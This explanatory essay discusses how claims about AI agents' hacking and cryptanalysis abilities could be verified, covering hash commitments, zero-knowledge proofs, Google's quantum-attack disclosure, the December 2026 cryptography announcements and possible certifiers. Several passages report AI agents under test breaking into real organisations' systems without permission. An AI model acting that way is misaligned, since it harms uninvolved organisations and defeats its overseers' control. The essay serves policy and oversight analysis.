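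The suspicion returned in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents under test had entered real organisations' systems. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* mentions commentators who wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off the companies' models. In Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, one analyst thought Anthropic was comparing its talent with OpenAI's. Constellation also saw a hint of a sales pitch in Anthropic's remark that its latest model had stopped after recognising a real target.

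Publicity is a poor explanation for these disclosures. Hugging Face had announced the attack on its systems before OpenAI came forward. The disclosures have led to lawsuits against OpenAI and questions from regulators for both companies. AISI, which has nothing to sell, soon reported similar behaviour in its own tests. The companies may still have chosen which details to emphasise. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* that John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works for a competitor, asked for a detailed transcript, partly to find out whether the agent in charge had known that its sub-agents were hacking.

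AI companies also have reasons to play down a danger. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic trying to persuade investors that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were not unacceptably risky. A certifier must therefore be able to catch understatement as well as exaggeration.

### What a certifier has to check

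"Our agent can break into well-defended companies by itself" combines four claims: that a flaw exists, that an attacker can use it on a system as people actually run it, that the AI found and used it without human help, and that the AI could do the same elsewhere. Evidence for one may not support the others.

*Antiproof* (2026) separates a proof of vulnerability from a proof of exploitability. A proof of vulnerability is a test showing that a program breaks a security rule in isolation, for instance by reading memory it should not. A proof of exploitability shows an attacker in a realistic setting gaining something from a deployed system, such as access to a file or a way past a login. Many flaws, such as single bugs in Firefox, never lead to a proof of exploitability, so an expert has to judge whether a proof of vulnerability matters.

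### Hash commitments

Suppose a vendor's agent has found a serious flaw and the software's maker needs two months to fix it. The vendor wants credit now but can't publish the details. It can use a hash commitment, which works like a sealed and dated envelope:

1. The vendor writes a full report, including the exploit.
2. It adds a long random number to the end.
3. It runs the whole document through a public formula called a hash function, which produces a short fingerprint. Changing one letter of the document changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make two documents with the same one.
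4. It publishes the fingerprint and keeps the document secret.
5. After the fix, it publishes the document and the random number. Anyone can run the formula again and compare the results.

The random number prevents guessing. Suppose a one-line report names one of 10,000 files and one of 100 types of flaw. Without the random number, an ordinary laptop could fingerprint all one million possibilities within seconds and see which one matched. A long enough random number creates far too many possibilities to try.

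Anthropic used this method in April 2026 for some of the flaws and exploits that Claude Mythos Preview had found. Most of the flaws had no fix yet, so the company published fingerprints of its documents and promised to release the documents themselves once disclosure was over. When it releases one, readers can confirm that Anthropic had it in April and has not changed it since.

A fingerprint doesn't prove that the document behind it is accurate. The document could describe an exploit that fails, a flaw that a human found, or no flaw at all, and nobody can tell until the vendor reveals it. A dishonest vendor could also publish 500 fingerprints and reveal only the few documents that turned out to be accurate. Readers should ask how many fingerprints a vendor has published and whether it has set a date for revealing all the documents.

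### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a secret is genuine without revealing it. The usual illustration is a ring-shaped tunnel with one entrance. The path splits left and right at the entrance, and a locked door at the far end connects the two sides. A woman claims to know the door's code and wants to convince a man that she does without telling him the code.

1. She walks in by the left or the right path while he looks away.
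2. He comes to the entrance, tosses a coin and calls out the side on which she must come back.
3. If she knows the code, she can always obey, because she can go through the door when she needs to. If she doesn't, she can obey only if she happened to choose that side, which is half the time.
4. They repeat the exercise until he is satisfied.

A cheat has a 1 in 2 chance of passing each round, so the chance of passing every round is about 1 in 1,000 after 10 rounds, 1 in a million after 20, and 1 in a trillion after 40. The verifier never learns the code. He could not convince a friend with a film of the exercise, because two people who had agreed on the calls beforehand could make an identical film.

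For software, the secret is the input that triggers the flaw. Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues (2023), in *Cheesecloth*, describe a tool that turns a public program into an enormous set of mathematical checks. Some confirm that each step of a run follows correctly from the one before. Others confirm that the program did something forbidden, such as using memory it had already released. The researcher who knows the exploit then proves, without revealing it, that it passes all the checks.

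Cuéllar and colleagues built the tool because a researcher who finds a flaw must decide whether to tell the public or only the maker, the question that divided Culp and Schneier. A zero-knowledge proof would be most useful against a company that dismisses a flaw as theoretical, since customers and regulators could see that a working exploit existed. A company that wants to repair the flaw would still need the details.

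### What the DARPA projects achieved

DARPA, the US military's research agency, began funding work on such proofs around 2020. Its *Researchers Demonstrate Potential for Zero-Knowledge Proofs in Vulnerability Disclosure* (2021) describes two early results. A team led by the company Galois took about eight minutes to convince another party that a known flaw existed in a small graphics tool. A team from the security company Trail of Bits proved that it could open a smart lock without the key, while keeping the method secret. Its proofs for the lock's type of chip took between 23 and 256 seconds to check on a desktop computer.

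Larger programs took longer, and Galois' *Advancing the State of the Art in Zero Knowledge Proofs* gives times for three of them. The entry for OpenSSL, a library that encrypts internet traffic, refers to Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw that let attackers read servers' memory.

| Program | Early time | Time in March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GRIT, a small graphics tool | 17 minutes (October 2020) | 1 minute 33 seconds |
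| FFmpeg, a media library | 1 hour 47 minutes (April 2021) | 10 minutes 29 seconds |
| OpenSSL | 2 days 23 hours (April 2022) | 7 hours 45 minutes |

Eight hours is a reasonable wait for proof of a serious flaw. A bigger limitation is that all three flaws were already public and were in old versions of the programs. For some programs, Cuéllar and colleagues also had to divide the code by hand before the tool could handle it. The proofs apply to a mathematical model of the program and its surroundings, so they come closer to showing that a vulnerability exists than to showing that an attack would succeed at a real company.

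Zero-knowledge proofs suit blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies, unusually well. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025) explains that a proof can use the same rules as the live system, so a valid proof guarantees that the exploit would work there. The claimant can prove, without touching an account, that an attack would drain it. Blockchains are public in a way that almost no other live system is. An outsider has no copy of a hosted service, such as the hospital's booking system, and so has nothing to base a proof on. Zero-knowledge proofs are therefore least helpful for hosted services, where an absolute rule of consent leaves the public most exposed.

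A proof that an exploit works does not show that an AI wrote it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a way for a company to commit to a particular model and then prove that the model produced a given response. A vendor could use this to show that an exploit came from its model and not from an employee. Anyone checking the claim would also need to see the instructions the model received, since a person might have put most of the answer in them.

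### Google's secret quantum attack

Google made the best-known use of this method in March 2026. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) found a way for a future quantum computer to break elliptic curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin and much internet traffic, with far fewer resources than earlier methods needed. They estimated that a machine with fewer than half a million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, could do it in about nine minutes, though no existing quantum computer is close to that size.

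Earlier researchers had normally published such methods in full. Babbush and colleagues thought the details had become too dangerous to share, but worried that an unsupported claim could damage confidence in cryptocurrencies. Before publishing, they told the US government, according to Google's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*. They published a fingerprint of the secret design and a zero-knowledge proof that it gave correct answers on about 9,000 test inputs. A formula generated the inputs from the design itself, so the team could not pick easy ones.

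The proof covered only part of the headline claim, showing that Google had a design of a stated size for the most computationally demanding step of the attack. The nine-minute figure also depended on ordinary assumptions about how fast and reliable future machines would be, which readers had to judge for themselves.

In April the proof system failed embarrassingly. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) announced a proof of an even better design. The design was fake, but Google's original checking software accepted the proof because of mistakes in Google's code. The design appeared to use none of a basic operation that the attack requires, and Bischoff points out in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that this was obviously false. A subtler forgery might have fooled people. Google repaired the code, and its scientific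 claims survived. Trail of Bits concluded that such proofs do not remove the need for trust. People now have to trust the programmers who wrote the proof software instead of scientific experts.

The secret lasted about two months. Craig Gidney (2026), one of the Google researchers, congratulates André Schrottenloher in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*. Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, had worked out a similar design from the team's earlier papers. Ivezic (2026) notes in *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* that Schrottenloher's version needed slightly more qubits but fewer operations, and that anyone can now inspect it.

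Gidney had expected the secret to come out within the year, and thinks it was a mistake to announce the solution while hiding it. Such an announcement draws many more people to the problem, and knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. Criminals and spies also learn whom to threaten for the details. He concludes, "We should just publish openly."

That conclusion is too broad, because makers can often fix an ordinary software flaw within the two months it stays secret. Two months of secrecy helps little with cryptography, which takes years to replace in banks, phones and passports. Gidney's objections also apply to an announcement without a proof, which attracts the same attention and gives readers less reason to believe it.

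### The December 2026 announcement

A more serious case arose on 2 December, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) announced that AI companies had told it of discoveries affecting cryptography now in use. The companies published no proof. The NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers.

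Two days earlier, Anthropic had published research on theoretical weaknesses in some of those new standards, so it was unclear whether the NSA meant the same weaknesses. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, told journalists on 3 December that the discovery was separate, new and valid. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms. He saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to use the discovery.

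On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI explained a little more in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They withheld the names of the algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Both companies brought their move to post-quantum standards forward to the first half of 2027.

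By then the gaps in the disclosure had done some harm. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) calls the disclosure messy and confusing. People speculated that widely used encryption had collapsed and that banks would be vulnerable within days. The public still doesn't know whether the discoveries break any algorithms or only weaken them.

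There is still good evidence that the discoveries are real. The NCSC has expert cryptographers and sells nothing. Its advice to move to stronger standards is more credible because it is part of GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, which might prefer that foreign targets kept using weak encryption. But Whitehouse said the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and he did not explain how anyone had checked it. If British experts accepted the NSA's assessment instead of repeating the work, the public has little more than one confirmation rather than two.

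There is a reasonable case for withholding the names of the algorithms, because defenders should move to the new standards whichever algorithm is weak. Whitehouse said that about 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection and that ordinary users will get it through automatic updates. Publishing the names now would help attackers choose where to look and would barely change the advice to defenders.

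Secrecy will probably not last long enough for the slowest organisations, though. Britain's timetable gives even the highest-priority systems until the end of 2030. Two companies have already found such weaknesses separately, and they argue that laboratories in other countries will make similar discoveries. They used that argument to oppose restrictions on cryptographic research by American companies, so they had an interest in how the public understood the news.

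The companies could have given outsiders more to check without helping attackers much. They could have published a cryptographic hash of the technical report, which would later prove that the report existed by that date and had not been changed since. They could also have asked a few named cryptographers outside government to read the report in confidence and state publicly how serious its findings were.

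How easily a certifier could check a claim depends on the attack. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), discusses two earlier findings by Claude. One was an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, that ran in a few hours against a weaker version. Anyone with the code could see that it recovered keys. A certifier can test an attack that fast without the code, by creating a new key pair, giving the claimant the public key and waiting for them to return the secret key.

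Claude's other finding sped up an attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, but the attack is still too slow to run, so nobody can test it by running it. A computer can check a formal proof of the speed-up, but Green warns that experts must still check that the theorem means what everyone thinks it means. Anthropic published both results openly in July because they affected no system in use, according to *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

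### Comparing possible certifiers

Technical methods reduce how much people have to trust a certifier, but someone still has to write the claim precisely, inspect the test and take responsibility for the result. The table gives a rough judgement of five candidates for this role.

| Certifier | Independence | Skill | Access | Risk of leaks | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target's owner | Low, since it wants to protect its reputation | Varies widely | Its own logs, but not the agent | Low | To customers and regulators |
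| Government institute, such as AISI | No sales motive, but political pressures | High | Depends on agreements with AI companies | Fairly low, but spies have a strong motive | To ministers and parliament, except for secret work |
| Independent evaluator, such as METR | Fairly high, but needs companies' cooperation | High, with few staff | What each company allows | Moderate | Mainly through its reputation |
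| Bug bounty platform | Moderate, since the owners pay it | High for single flaws | The report and often the affected system | Moderate, since it holds many unfixed flaws | Through contracts |
| Peer reviewers | High, with rules on conflicts of interest | High, but they seldom run the attack | The paper and sometimes the code | Moderate | Weak, since they are usually anonymous |

A system's owner is best placed to confirm what an agent reached, as the dispute over McKinsey's files showed, but shouldn't be relied on to judge how embarrassing the access was. The owner also can't tell whether a person was guiding the agent. A bounty platform can confirm that a flaw is real, but not how much people helped the agent find it. XBOW's first place on HackerOne, for example, showed only that its findings were valid.

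Peer reviewers are good at spotting bad arguments. Competent reviewers would probably have stopped the ransomware paper, which appeared as a working paper. Peer review is less useful for urgent or secret claims, because it takes months and requires sharing the details with several unpaid strangers.

AISI and METR are best placed to judge what an agent can do, since both have experience running models. METR has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations. But a company that dislikes an evaluator's conclusions can refuse access next time, and the evaluator knows this. Giving evaluators a legal right of access would help more than any promise of independence.

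Rival companies could also certify capability claims. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models for safety that summer. A competitor has the skill and a motive to find exaggerations. But both companies gain if the public believes AI in general is powerful, and neither would willingly give the other a secret exploit.

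Leaks have happened to organisations with strong reasons to prevent them. In 2022 HackerOne dismissed an employee who had taken other people's vulnerability reports and resubmitted them to customers for money. The NSA kept a Windows exploit for years, until someone stole it and published it in April 2017. Microsoft had issued a fix a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. In May the WannaCry ransomware used the exploit to disrupt hospitals across Britain.

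Adding certifiers makes a verdict more credible but also makes a leak more likely. If each of five certifiers had a 2% chance of leaking the exploit, the chance of at least one leak would be nearly 10%. Most certifiers do not need access to the exploit, however. One body could watch the attack work, and the others could examine that body's procedures and records.

A government certifier that also spies has a further conflict of interest. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* warns that intelligence agencies are likely to keep major breakthroughs against encryption secret. An agency that receives every serious discovery first could use it against foreign targets before telling defenders. A civilian certifier such as AISI would reduce this danger, though governments can still pass information from a civilian body to their intelligence agencies.

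### A witnessed test

For most claims about agents, a certifier could combine these methods to test the agent without using a stranger's system. Suppose a vendor claims that its agent can break into companies that use a widely sold email server. The certifier buys the product, installs it with the latest fixes on an isolated network and places a secret random phrase on it. The vendor agrees in advance on the number of attempts and then has no contact with the agent. If the agent returns the phrase, the certifier knows that it broke into the server.

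The certifier would see the attack in its own logs and could report the flaw to the product's maker. Its public certificate would state which versions it tested, whether anyone was defending the network, how many attempts failed and what help the agent received. The vendor could not report one success and omit 49 failures, as it could after a series of uninvited break-ins. If the flaw had no fix yet, the certificate could leave out the product's name and include a fingerprint of the full report.

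This answers the question that a buyer or a minister normally has, and it requires some computers and a few weeks' work. It would not satisfy a vendor that wants to name a famous victim. It also would not show how the agent would do against a company's own mistakes. To test that, the certifier would need a consenting owner.

### Confidential reports and regular audits

A vendor that arranges its own test is likely to cover only the capabilities it wants certified. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to report the capabilities that nobody wants to advertise. AI developers, outside evaluators and others who discover a dangerous capability would report it in confidence to a coordinator, preferably within the US government. The coordinator would assess the evidence and pass important reports to the agencies and companies able to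 prepare defences.

This proposal extends coordinated disclosure to cases where no single maker can issue a fix. The companies did roughly this in December, when they told the government first and it warned operators. But the proposal deals mainly with getting information to defenders, and the public would still need to know who had assessed a report and how sure they were. The coordinator would also hold secrets that any hostile government would want to steal, so it should keep as little detail as it can.

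Brundage and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, focus on companies rather than individual capabilities. They want outside auditors with secure access to confidential information to verify leading AI developers' safety and security claims. They define four levels of assurance, ranging from a limited audit of particular systems over a fixed period to continuous checking designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

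An auditor of this kind could have answered much of the suspicion about the summer's incidents by reading the transcripts and checking whether the companies' accounts were fair. Regular audits also reduce a company's control over timing, because they happen whether or not it has good news. But the comparison with financial auditing also raises a concern, because companies usually choose and pay their financial auditors, who have missed some enormous frauds. Brundage and colleagues also focus on a handful of leading developers, so a start-up that runs its agent on someone else's model could fall outside the system.

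### When a certifier's own test goes wrong

A certifier has to run dangerous tests to find out whether an offensive agent is dangerous, and expertise and good motives do not always prevent accidents. In July, agents under test at AISI acted against real people and organisations. Anthropic's models also reached real companies from environments that Irregular supplied.

AISI handled the aftermath fairly well. According to Out-Law, it isolated the affected systems, cut off access to the models and briefed the NCSC on the day it discovered the problem. It then published a 35-page technical report on its own mistakes. A private certifier would have had more reason to keep quiet, because it might lose customers. Any official scheme should therefore make certifiers report their accidents to someone who does not depend on them, compensate the people they harm, and stop testing until an outsider has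 approved the repairs.

These risks are also a reason to refuse some requests. AISI has already shown that leading models can take over a well-protected imitation network. A vendor that wants a certificate that its agent can do the same is asking the certifier to run a hazardous test for advertising. A hospital group deciding whether to disconnect an old records system has a better claim on the certifier's time, because the result would affect its decision.
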